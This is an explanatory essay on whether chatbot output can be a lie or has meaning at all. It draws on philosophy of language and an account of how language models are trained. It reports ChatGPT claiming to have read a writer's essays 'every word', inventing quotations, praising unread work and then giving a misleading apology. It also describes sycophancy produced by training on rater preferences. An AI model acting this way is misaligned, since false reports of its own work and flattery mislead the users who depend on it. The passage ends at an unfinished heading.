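# Whether AI models deceive or only produce text, and why the answer matters to their readers

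## How a chatbot produces a sentence, and a conversation that reads like a lie

A chatbot is a program that converses with its users, usually in the first person. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on a language model, which is a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numerical connections) that engineers train to predict how a text continues. Chatbots get a great deal right, but they also make false statements in the same assured voice, including some about what they have read, what they can do and why they went wrong. Some people call this lying and others call it error, while a number of linguists and philosophers hold that the output means nothing until a reader gives it a meaning. The disagreement draws on much older work about meaning, assertion, belief and deception. It matters in practice because readers guard against a liar differently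 than they guard against a faulty instrument.

### The Guinzburg conversation

In early June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published unedited screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT in *Diabolus Ex Machina*. She wanted help choosing which of her essays to link in a query letter to a literary agent. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026), a philosophy of language paper, quotes much of the exchange.

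ChatGPT first invited Guinzburg to send the essays so that it could pick out the strongest. She asked how it would know. It replied, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would." Guinzburg pasted a link to an essay on Medium, a blogging site, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" of "unflinching emotional clarity". She sent more links, and it praised those too. In one reply it called the selection "a fantastic spread" and offered to draft a paragraph of the letter, though Guinzburg notes that she had never asked for help with writing anything.

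Then Guinzburg grew suspicious and asked whether ChatGPT was actually reading the essays. She said she was surprised that its last response didn't mention Madonna or Instagram. "I am actually reading them—every word," ChatGPT replied. It said that the Madonna line had stuck with it, and so had the bit about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". Guinzburg pointed out that she had written no such lines. ChatGPT had taken both topics from her question and supplied the rest.

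ChatGPT then apologized and promised "a full, honest response". It said that it had only limited access to linked pages. It could usually retrieve posts on Medium, but Substack, a newsletter platform, was more restricted, and it had failed to open one essay there. It said its earlier response had left out Madonna and Instagram "because I never saw them". Stone and Stojnić write that ChatGPT had not read the Medium essays either, though its explanation implied that it had. At some point the chatbot also called itself "careless and dishonest", a description that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes and rejects in *LLMs*, an essay from the same month.

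The screenshots show what appeared on Guinzburg's screen, not what OpenAI's software did with her links. So Marcus writes that the model "probably" was not reading them, while Stone and Stojnić say this without qualification. The lines the model invented are strong evidence that it wasn't reading the links, but not proof, because a language model can also misquote a text it has.

English has few neutral verbs for what a chatbot does. The usual ones are "replied" and "answered," which don't have to imply that anyone meant anything.

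### How the next word arrives

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word and sometimes only part of one. The software first cuts the conversation into tokens and swaps each for a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then takes the whole sequence so far and calculates a score for every token in that vocabulary, according to how well each would serve as the next one. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If *s(i)* is the score of token *i*, then

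*p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)*,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses.

Suppose the text so far ends "I am actually reading them, every", and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with made-up scores of 5 for "word", 3 for "single" and 0 for "night". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 88, 12 and 1 per cent. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are closer together, at about 69, 25 and 6 per cent. The software draws one token at random in these proportions (this is called sampling), adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. A paragraph takes a few hundred such rounds. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

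Most of the model's sophistication is in how it calculates the scores. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention lets the processing of one token draw on related tokens elsewhere in the sequence. In Stone and Stojnić's example, the model's numbers for "racket" form one pattern near "tennis" and "serve" and another near "din" and "banging", so the model doesn't continue a sentence about noise with words about tennis. Researchers have found good evidence that models separate word senses in this way. "Autocomplete" is therefore a fair description of the task, but it understates how much structure a network needs to do it well.

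The scores depend only on the sequence so far and the numbers fixed in training. If the text of Guinzburg's essay wasn't in the sequence, no step in the procedure consulted the essay, but "every word" could still be the most likely continuation of the sentence.

### Where the scores come from

Engineers set those numbers in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and an automatic procedure compares these with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. It is close to zero if the probability was nearly 100 per cent, and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The procedure then adjusts all the network's numbers slightly to make the penalty smaller. The network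 learns grammar and facts this way, without anyone writing them in. For example, after training on many sentences about Spain, it gives "Madrid" a high probability after "the capital of Spain is", because doing so reduces the penalty.

When the training text agrees on something, the probable continuation tends to be true. This isn't so for an essay the model has never seen. The scores track how plausible a sentence is, and most of the sentences that would be plausible in the essay aren't there. The resulting inventions are usually called "hallucinations."

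A model that has only been pre-trained does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with three more, since its training text includes lists of questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers first train it further on sample conversations, which largely produces its helpful first-person voice. Paid raters then compare alternative answers to the same request, and the engineers use their choices to train another network, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, the engineers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

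Stone and Stojnić point out that the reward model scores pieces of text in their setting, and that nothing guarantees it will favour texts that convey one claim over texts that convey another. It also reflects what raters in general preferred, not what the current user thinks or needs. OpenAI researchers described the method in 2022 and named honesty as an aim, along with helpfulness and harmlessness. But raters also like agreement and praise, so a model trained on their choices can drift towards flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. The aim of honesty and the raters' liking for praise both affect the same set of numbers. This training can accidentally reward a warm opinion of an essay the model hasn't read.

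### What else goes into the conversation

The user's messages are only part of the sequence that the model continues. The company that runs the chatbot usually places a system prompt before them, with instructions on how to behave that users do not normally see. The product may also give the model tools. To open a web page, for example, the model outputs a request in a set format. Separate software recognises the request, tries to fetch the page, and adds whatever comes back to the sequence as text. The model can then draw on that text as it does on the user's messages.

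Each of those steps can fail. The product may have no such tool, the model may not produce the request, or the website may block it. In an earlier case, from May 2024, Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. The summary it produced was entirely invented. As the programmer Simon Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, The Verge had instructed ChatGPT's browsing software to stay out, and ChatGPT should have responded that the page was inaccessible. Web addresses often contain words from a headline, and a model can use these to write something that sounds like the article. The user may see nothing on the screen that distinguishes a summary of a page from a guess at its contents.

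Many newer models also write out reasoning before they answer. They work through the request step by step, producing this text token by token as usual, and then continue from it to the final answer. The product may show users only a summary of the reasoning. Writing it first means the text can include the fact that a page failed to load before the model produces any praise of the page. Marcus, a critic of the technology, thought in June 2025 that the reasoning models then available would probably have done markedly better in a conversation like Guinzburg's, although they still made things up in other ways. Stone and Stojnić likewise describe ChatGPT's failures there as typical of chatbots around early 2025. The conversation is useful as an example to analyze, but it doesn't show how often current systems do the same.

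### Error, lie and misleading statement

When a person makes an error, they say something false that they believe is true, as when a colleague misreads the calendar and tells you the meeting is at three. People also call any wrong output an error, such as a bathroom scale showing five kilos too many, and this kind of error requires no beliefs. The two uses are easy to confuse when talking about chatbots. Someone who protests that ChatGPT "just made a mistake" may mean that it produced a wrong output, as the scale did, or that it sincerely believed something false. The second meaning assumes as much about ChatGPT's inner workings as an accusation of lying does.

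Traditionally, a lie is defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. For example, a man lies when he tells his manager that he has sent a report, knowing it is still a draft, so that she will stop asking.

A misleading statement leads the hearer to a false conclusion, even if the statement itself is true. When asked about the report, the man says "I was working on it on Saturday". He worked on it for only ten minutes, but he hopes she will infer that it is nearly done. ChatGPT's apology to Guinzburg contains a similar statement. It said it could usually retrieve Medium posts, which may or may not have been accurate as a general description of the product. Either way, the implication about her Medium essays was false.

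Philosophers dispute the last clause in the definition of a lie, the intention to deceive. For example, a teenager might dent the car while his father watches from the window. The boy knows his father saw, but he stands next to the dent with the keys in his hand and says "I haven't touched the car." He has no hope of being believed, so he can hardly be trying to deceive, yet most people would say he is lying. Philosophers call such cases bald-faced lies. Some conclude that lying only requires asserting what you believe to be false. Defenders of the traditional definition answer that the boy must hope to plant some doubt, or that he isn't seriously asserting anything. The underlying disagreement is about whether lying is wrong because it attacks the hearer's beliefs or because it abuses the act of vouching for something.

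A contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, uses "bald-faced" in its everyday sense of "brazen" to describe an exchange with ChatGPT. ChatGPT cited a study showing that tweets bring a paper 9 per cent more citations, credited it to a leading scientific association, and then said it had all been a mistake. The contributor writes that this would unquestionably have been lying if a human had done it, but that accusing software of wilful lying is another matter.

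### Four questions in one

"Was it lying?" runs several questions together, and the sentence "I am actually reading them—every word" serves to separate them.

In ordinary English, these words mean that the speaker read something, and "them" refers to Guinzburg's essays. People who doubt that chatbot output has meaning doubt that the words meant this when a language model produced them.

To assert something is to present it as true and be answerable for it. When ChatGPT produces a sentence, ChatGPT might be asserting it, or OpenAI might be, or nobody.

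The system probably didn't read the essays, but that alone doesn't make its claim to have read them a lie. For it to be a lie, something in the system would also have to represent the essays as unread, in a way that guides what the system does, while it produced text saying it had read them.

A chatbot aims to mislead someone only if it produces a reply because of the false belief the reply would cause. The fact that a reply left someone with a false belief is not enough to show this.

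Ordinary cases show that these questions can get different answers. An actor who shouts "The house is on fire!" on stage utters a meaningful sentence that he knows is untrue, but he asserts nothing and misleads no one. An automatic sign at a railway station shows "on time" above an empty platform. The words have a meaning and passengers can hold the railway answerable for them, but the sign has no beliefs and nobody meant to fool anyone. The boy beside the dented car asserts what he believes is false, though he has no chance of deceiving his father. A family that leaves the lights on while on holiday is trying to mislead burglars without saying or writing anything.

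Writers on the Guinzburg conversation have answered different questions from this list. Stone and Stojnić argue that ChatGPT's sentences are meaningful and often false, but insist that this leaves open whether ChatGPT itself asserted or meant anything. Marcus first describes the exchange as "lie after lie", then adds in an asterisked note that language models do not really lie, because they have no real intentions. Marcus's answer to the question about aim is therefore no, which is enough to dismiss the charge on the traditional definition, since a lie needs a yes to all four questions. People who think the boy by the car is lying can't dismiss the charge just because there was no intention to deceive. They would have to ask whether ChatGPT asserted anything and whether it took the opposite to be true.

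The question of whether ChatGPT's words mean anything comes before the others, and it also bears on milder complaints than lying. Stone and Stojnić point out that calling the invented Instagram line a hallucination already assumes that ChatGPT's output could have described Guinzburg's essay correctly. If the words had no meaning when ChatGPT produced them, they were not false either, and Guinzburg's own reading of them misled her.

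## Does a sentence need an intention behind it to mean something?

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that nothing a chatbot produces has a literal meaning. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, along with other attitudes such as beliefs about what the words mean.
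2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Literal meaning here is sentence meaning, or what the words express in their language on that occasion, whatever else the speaker hopes to get across. If literal meaning requires intentions and models have none, then a model's sentences have no literal meaning. Anyone who thinks that a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence therefore has to reject one of those premises. Whether models have intentions depends on how they work and what training can give them. The claim that meaning requires intentions is about language in general, and philosophers were arguing over it long before chatbots existed.

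### Grice's account

The idea that meaning comes from intentions owes most to the British philosopher Paul Grice. On his 1957 account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a response in her audience, such as a belief, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends their recognition to be part of why they respond.

Suppose a host wants her guests to go home. If she quietly turns down the heating and they leave because they are cold, she gets what she wanted, but she didn't mean anything by turning it down. If she says "Well, it's getting late", she means that they should go. She relies on the guests to recognize what she wants and to leave partly for that reason.

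This is an account of speaker meaning. Grice hoped to use it to explain sentence meaning too. Roughly, English words would mean what they do because of what English speakers regularly mean by them. But someone can accept that explanation without accepting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise. If the intentions of past speakers gave "late" its meaning, the word might keep that meaning when something without intentions produces it.

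The premise requires an intention each time someone uses a sentence, and Stone and Stojnić explain that later philosophers gave reasons for this. David Kaplan argued that intention determines even which word someone has uttered. "Racket" the noise and "racket" the sports equipment are two words with the same spelling, and on his view a speaker says the one she intends to repeat. Saul Kripke argued that a person who picks up a name from someone else must intend to use it for the same thing. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer using it to talk about the emperor.

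### Bats, glasses and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from sentences whose meaning English alone does not settle. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window," which could be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. She believes it is the animal, but it is really the sports kind, and everyone else can see this. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean sports equipment. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If that is right, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even though her listeners had every reason to choose the other one.

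In another version, Sita can tell that the thing is one kind of bat or the other, but not which. It would then be very odd for her to say the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one exception. Sita may overhear the remark and pass it on ("Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window") without knowing which kind the speaker meant. The first speaker's intention then determines what "bat" means.

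Pronouns raise the same difficulty. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will assume that Maya was wearing the glasses, but readers who know that Sita needs her red glasses to see that far will assume that Sita was. With other background, one woman could even be wearing the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only the speaker's intention can select one of these readings. On their view, if a language model produced the two sentences with no intention, no reading would be the correct one, and so the sentences would, strictly speaking, be meaningless.

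Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, so "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Similarly, "boot" in "There is something in the boot" may mean footwear or the back of a car, depending on whether the speaker is using Canadian or British English. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye say Sita can't use "boot" for the back of a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to think they will understand her. So on their view, an intention is necessary for meaning but doesn't guarantee it.

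These cases show that English sentences often have several possible meanings and that something has to settle which one is meant. It is less clear that a sentence means nothing when nothing settles this, since it may lack a single definite meaning and still have several possible ones. If the window is empty, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false whether "bat" means the animal or the club. Similarly, if ChatGPT never retrieved Guinzburg's essays, its claim to be reading them, "every word", is false on any ordinary interpretation of "reading" and "them".

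Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make a concession about Malik. They say the content of a model's sentence about tallness is indeterminate, assuming the model isn't "piggy-backing" on an earlier message from the user. But most chatbot output does follow a user's message. If a parent asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the chatbot replies "Malik is quite tall", the parent's question supplies the comparison.

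### From some words to all words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye recognize that ambiguous words alone don't support a conclusion about every word, so they give a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and people could interpret any set of them in endlessly many ways. They get their meanings in a language from conventions, which are arbitrary. Conventions change over time, as with "awful", and differ between places, as with "boot". Speakers and listeners can only communicate if they settle on the same ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply to a particular utterance.

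This would answer the point about the empty window. "Bat" has two possible meanings because Sita is speaking English. In another possible language, the same sound might mean "cloud" or nothing at all. If the speaker's attitudes are what make her words English, then "bat" from a producer with no attitudes doesn't have even those two possible meanings.

One objection is that this asks too much of ordinary speakers, since small children talk perfectly well without any thoughts about conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes can be implicit, which means they show up in what people do, though people may not be able to put them into words. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, each connected to the word "bat". If a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to speak, that connection is her implicit intention to talk about the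 animal.

The argument's weak step is the last one, from conventions to the speaker's intention. In the "boot" example, the speaker could be using either of two varieties of English, and her intention is a natural way to decide between them. But the example doesn't show that only intention can determine which language words belong to. Where the words came from, or the process that produced them, might also determine it.

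### The "illusion" of meaning

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had reached a similar conclusion by considering how people read. They point out that people interpret even an absent stranger's text by building a partial picture of who wrote it and what the writer and reader both know. People read a language model's text the same way, because they are disposed to find meaning and intent in any language they know. But the model's text, they argue, is not based on any intent to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's state of mind, and its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They conclude that the reader's grasp of the implicit meaning is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". They therefore call a language model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together forms of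 words according to probabilities "without any reference to meaning".

The parrots paper's account of what readers do is plausible, and it explains why fluent text is so hard to read as mere text. But "implicit meaning" suggests speaker meaning, which is what a writer has in mind beyond the words. Someone who thinks ChatGPT wanted to reassure her may well be under an illusion about ChatGPT, but it doesn't follow that she is under one about what the English words "every word" mean. An essay in Startwords, a digital humanities journal, credits the paper with starting an important discussion but replies that in the historical disciplines it is far from obvious that all meaning comes down to intention.

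Stone and Stojnić describe three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if whatever produced it has communicative intentions, and chatbots don't have communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Bender, Gebru and colleagues, deny that the output is meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever instead credit ChatGPT with intentions, beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić think ordinary users are right that the output is meaningful and sceptics are probably right that chatbots lack communicative intentions, so they reject the claim that meaningful output requires such intentions.

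### The doctor's text message

Stone and Stojnić begin with people who say things they don't mean. A doctor accidentally sends a nurse a school reminder meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse gives a patient a test at four o'clock. When the doctor complains, she can fairly answer that she was following his instructions. Stone and Stojnić say it would be bizarre to insist that she was under an illusion of meaning. She understood the message correctly, even though the doctor meant something else.

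They also describe a doctor who looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means that Mary should receive it at six o'clock. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago, so the nurse gives the medicine to Jane at seven. Again the nurse followed the doctor's words rather than what he had in mind.

These examples are good evidence against the idea that words mean whatever their speaker has in mind. They are weaker evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold only that words need an intention behind them to mean something. The doctor intended to write to his child in English, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that "the test" in his message meant the school test and that the nurse misunderstood it. An example that refuted their premise would need meaningful words with no suitable intention behind them.

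Machines seem to produce meaningful messages that no one individually intends. A bank's form letter inserts your name and balance, and a sign at a railway station displays the current state of the trains. The usual explanation, which Stone and Stojnić accept for these cases, is that the meaning comes from the people who designed the system. Engineers decided what information the sign would take in and which words would report it, so the sign extends their purposes. This leaves the puzzle of how "you" in the letter can refer to a customer the designers never met. The puzzle isn't peculiar to machines, since a billboard that says "Jesus loves you" also addresses strangers.

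The station sign is therefore consistent with the premise about intentions, as long as the intentions may belong to the designers. Chatbots are harder to explain this way, because they generally have no table of facts to put into words, and no engineer decided which sentence should report which fact. When ChatGPT produced "those pieces", apparently about Guinzburg's essays, nobody at OpenAI had chosen that phrase to refer to them. Stone and Stojnić conclude that if chatbot output is meaningful, the explanation has to lie in how chatbots themselves operate.

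### Words from a mechanism

Stone and Stojnić first ask what makes a sound or mark a word. Sound or spelling alone can't be the answer, because "capital" and "Capitol" can sound the same, and a misspelt word is still that word. Most theorists appeal to the speaker's intention. Stone and Stojnić reply with research on how people produce speech.

According to standard models in psycholinguistics, speaking starts with a message in the speaker's mind. The concepts in the message activate entries in a mental store of words, and the activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog also partly activates "cat" and "bone". The most active entry then goes to later stages that work out the grammar and the sounds. It is usually the right entry, but sometimes a related one is more active, and a speaker who intends to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". The word she said was still "bat",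 so Stone and Stojnić argue that the automatic, fallible selection of an entry determines which word a speaker says.

An entry belongs to a word because of its history. People learn words from other people, in chains that lead back to the word's first use. "Racket" for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound, while "racket" for the sports equipment goes back through French and Latin names of games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. Two people say the same word if the entries they select go back to the same origin. Stone and Stojnić handle the aardvark the same way. Its owner has coined a new name that is spelled like the emperor's, so "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both at once.

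Some argue that a word has its ordinary meaning once someone has produced it, whether or not she intended that meaning. A quiz contestant who knows that cats belong to the family *Felidae* might slip and say "Rats belong to the family *Felidae*." Her answer is false, and she loses the point. Her slip doesn't make "rats" mean cats or leave the word meaningless.

The slip is better evidence than Sita's bat. When Sita mistakes the object in the window for an animal, both theories predict that she said something false, because she both intended and selected the animal word. In a slip, the speaker intends one word but selects another, and the sentence takes the meaning of the selected word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reasonably answer that the contestant still had a general intention to speak English, and that this is enough to give "rats" its English meaning. But that answer concedes part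 of their argument, because their cases were supposed to show that a specific intention picks out the meaning of a specific word, and "rats" has a definite meaning here that no specific intention picked out.

Stone and Stojnić think that language models select words in a comparable way. Training on text connects a model to the history of English words, and processing a sentence activates a pattern for a particular sense of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it refers to the mammal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the numbers that initially represent the word in the model, before attention adjusts them to the surrounding words.

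On Stone and Stojnić's view, a chatbot also doesn't have to take part in human conventions for its words to mean something, just as a chess program doesn't have to agree to the rules of chess for its outputs to count as moves. The outputs count because the program's designers built it to act in accordance with the rules. Stone and Stojnić require only that the words have conventional meanings and a history that connects them to meaningful use, and that the conversation be coherent in the right way.

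Both theories describe a connection between something inside the speaker and what she says. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, this connection is an implicit intention, and for Stone and Stojnić, it is the selection of an entry. The theories differ on what the thing inside the speaker must be. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a concept with its own content, such as Sita's concept of the animal, while Stone and Stojnić require an item that descends from the right word.

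### Who was wearing the glasses

This leaves the sentences about Maya and Malik, in which every word can have its ordinary meaning while the whole still has no definite meaning. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle such cases too. On their account, a pronoun refers to the most prominent candidate that fits it, and prominence depends partly on how the sentences connect.

Stone and Stojnić's example is "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him." "Him" is Phil if Liz's poke is a result of what Phil did, and Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. They claim that this is a fixed rule and not just a clue to what the speaker intended. As evidence, they cite a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reports that people hear "her" as a mistaken reference to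 Reagan, who is in the matching position in the first half, even though Thatcher would make sense. Stone and Stojnić say the sentence still sounds like a mistake even if the speaker immediately explains that he meant Thatcher. If the rule were only a clue to his intention, such strong evidence of what he meant would override it.

On this account, Sita would be the one wearing the red glasses if the second sentence explains how she could see so far, and Maya would be if it describes the woman Sita saw. But something still has to determine which it does. For a human speaker, Stone and Stojnić can point to the process that produced the sentence, as they do with words. For a chatbot, they cite good evidence that models distinguish senses of words, but no equally direct evidence that a model selects one connection between sentences when two would fit. They acknowledge that the wider programme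 needs more work. Until someone does it, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a fair point about output like the red glasses example, but a weaker one about "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

### A poem on the beach

In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine that you are walking on a beach and find lines of a Wordsworth poem in the sand. A wave comes in and, as it draws back, leaves another stanza below them. *What if?*, a critic's reply to Michaels, notes how often he has returned to this scene. Knapp and Michaels argue that you must either suppose that someone wrote the lines, perhaps a ghost or a living sea, or accept that they are an accident and only look like words.

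Knapp and Michaels take a more radical position than Bender, Gebru and colleagues. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* points out that the parrots paper treats meaning and intent as separate things and requires words to have a basis in intent. Knapp and Michaels deny that the two are separate. For them, asking what a text means is the same as asking what its author meant.

The poem seems to support Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who adapt a similar example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In their version, an ant crawling in sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. But neither the wave nor the ant has any connection with English, so the match is a coincidence. A language model's output matches English because the model was trained on a vast amount of it. So someone could agree that the poem in the sand means nothing and still think that a chatbot's sentence means something.

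Stone and Stojnić take that view. They say that marks left by a wave are not words, since no process selected them from a stock of words with a history. But this is in tension with another of their claims. They imagine three bots that produce the same conversation, one run by human intelligence, one by simple paraphrasing of retrieved text and one by a language model. They argue that critics should judge all three by the same standards, and that nothing is gained by drawing "complicated distinctions" about how the utterances arose. Yet if a wave produced the same conversation, their own theory implies that it would contain no words, because of how the marks arose. They therefore accept that a reader can be under an illusion of sentence meaning, but disagree with the sceptics about whether chatbot output creates that illusion.

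A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, and explain that the copier preserves the meaning Carson gave her text, whereas a photograph of the ant's trail has no meaning to preserve. Some philosophers think that model output gets its meaning from training text in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a thought experiment about a community that produces exactly the same strings of words as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same numbers and produce the same outputs. So, they argue, the model isn't sensitive to what makes text intelligible, only to patterns that go along with it.

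The model does seem insensitive to meaning, but so is a photocopier. It would make the same marks if it copied the other community's *Silent Spring*, and the copy would still mean what that community's author meant. So a machine can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. But a copier reproduces a text that someone wrote, while a model usually produces a new one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument works only if that difference matters. Stone and Stojnić think it doesn't, because people also make new sentences out of old words.

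### If the words say nothing

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot can't lie or be in error, because both require a statement and its output doesn't state anything. A bathroom scale that shows five kilos too many is wrong because its makers designed the display to report your weight. On their view, a chatbot's output doesn't report anything, so at most it can be a fault in a product that should have produced a different string.

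Even if a chatbot's output means nothing, people could still use it to deceive others. Deception doesn't require words, since a family can fool burglars by leaving the lights on. Similarly, a company could be deceiving readers if it knew they would form false beliefs from its chatbot's output and relied on this. Readers couldn't say the output told them something false, but they could still accuse the company of knowing what they would believe.

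Critics say that chatbots misdescribe their own abilities and invent quotations. Stone and Stojnić think that without sentence meaning, these critics would have to give up the word "false" and say that a chatbot produces text which readers tend to interpret as describing abilities it lacks. They find such phrasing cumbersome and evasive. But a view can be true even if it is awkward to state, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye put it more briefly by describing hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". They can then make nearly every criticism that Stone and Stojnić make, provided they can explain where the interpretation comes from.

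### Ersatz meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the trail's apparent meaning as a pretence. If Sita found the ant's trail, she would automatically read it as a sentence, even if she knew an ant had made it. She would treat it as though a competent English speaker had written it, but if pressed she would agree that the trail itself meant nothing. They call the result "ersatz meaning", and they think readers give it to chatbot output all the time.

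Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On this view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. You take it to mean the animal because only that would be relevant to your question, and because you're more likely to learn something from that reading. Taking it to mean sports equipment would be a poor choice, since it would make the sentence obviously false, but strictly speaking it wouldn't be a misunderstanding, because the output had no meaning to misunderstand.

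This explains how readers get from a string to a claim, but not why the claim is so often true. You could read an ant's trail just as charitably and learn nothing about mammals. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. That would leave the success of chatbots unexplained. The toy's answers have nothing to do with your question, whereas a model learns from text by people who mostly knew what the capital of Spain is, so its rate of success on such questions is no accident.

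Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this. They suggest that if chatbots don't assert anything, what people learn from them isn't testimony, but they leave open how people gain that knowledge instead. A natural proposal is that readers use a chatbot like a barometer, learning from the needle without thinking that it tells them anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to do something like this themselves when, in the example of Malik, they give the average height of a five-year-old boy as 102 to 109 centimetres, "according to ChatGPT".

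But a barometer needs a scale, and a chatbot's output is a good guide to mammals and capital cities only if you read it by the conventions of English. Those conventions constrain readers even when another reading would serve them better. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing the interpretation with the greatest expected benefit to our knowledge. When Guinzburg learned that the quoted lines were not in her essay, she could have looked for an interpretation that made ChatGPT's words true. Instead she said, rightly, that the lines were not hers. Similarly, if a chatbot's output is "take one tablet every four hours" and a patient takes four tablets every hour, the patient has misread it. It is hard to believe that the patient's only mistake was to choose a bad pretence.

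The best defence is that the pretence has rules. Once children have agreed that the chairs are ships, no child can decide alone how many ships there are. Similarly, readers who pretend that an English speaker wrote the output have to read it as English, so they can misread it. This makes the account workable, and for plain sentences Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard of truth and falsehood gives the same results as Stone and Stojnić's. A reader can say that ChatGPT's claim about Guinzburg's essays was false, or that it was false if read as English, and would point to the same evidence either way. Both accounts also rely on "Madrid" standing for a city in Spain, although a model trained only on text has never had any contact with the city.

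## Can a model trained on text refer to the world?

A word refers to something when it stands for that thing, as "Madrid" stands for a city in Spain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise was that language models lack the intentions and beliefs that meaning requires. One common reason for accepting it is that a model trained only on text has never dealt with anything else. Its training text may mention Madrid many thousands of times, but the model has had no contact with the city, so it is hard to see how it could intend to talk about Madrid or how its word could stand for the city.

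### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, illustrate the difficulty with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

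Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be friendly and coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, so it can't build anything. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say when A wrote about similar things. A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, the octopus has no useful answer.

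Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds or telegraph signals. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intention it can convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. The octopus receives only expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no number of them could reveal the intentions or the conventional meanings of English words.

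The story contains a prediction and a claim about meaning, and the two have fared differently since 2020. The prediction was that a system trained only on text would eventually give a reply that exposed its lack of understanding. When Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" But later models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say, but they underestimated how far a network can generalise from its training text.

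This doesn't refute the claim about meaning. Good answers can't settle whether it is true, since the claim is that even perfect answers would lack meaning. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, A never detects the octopus, and many readers will still feel that its signals mean nothing until A interprets them.

### Peano's name

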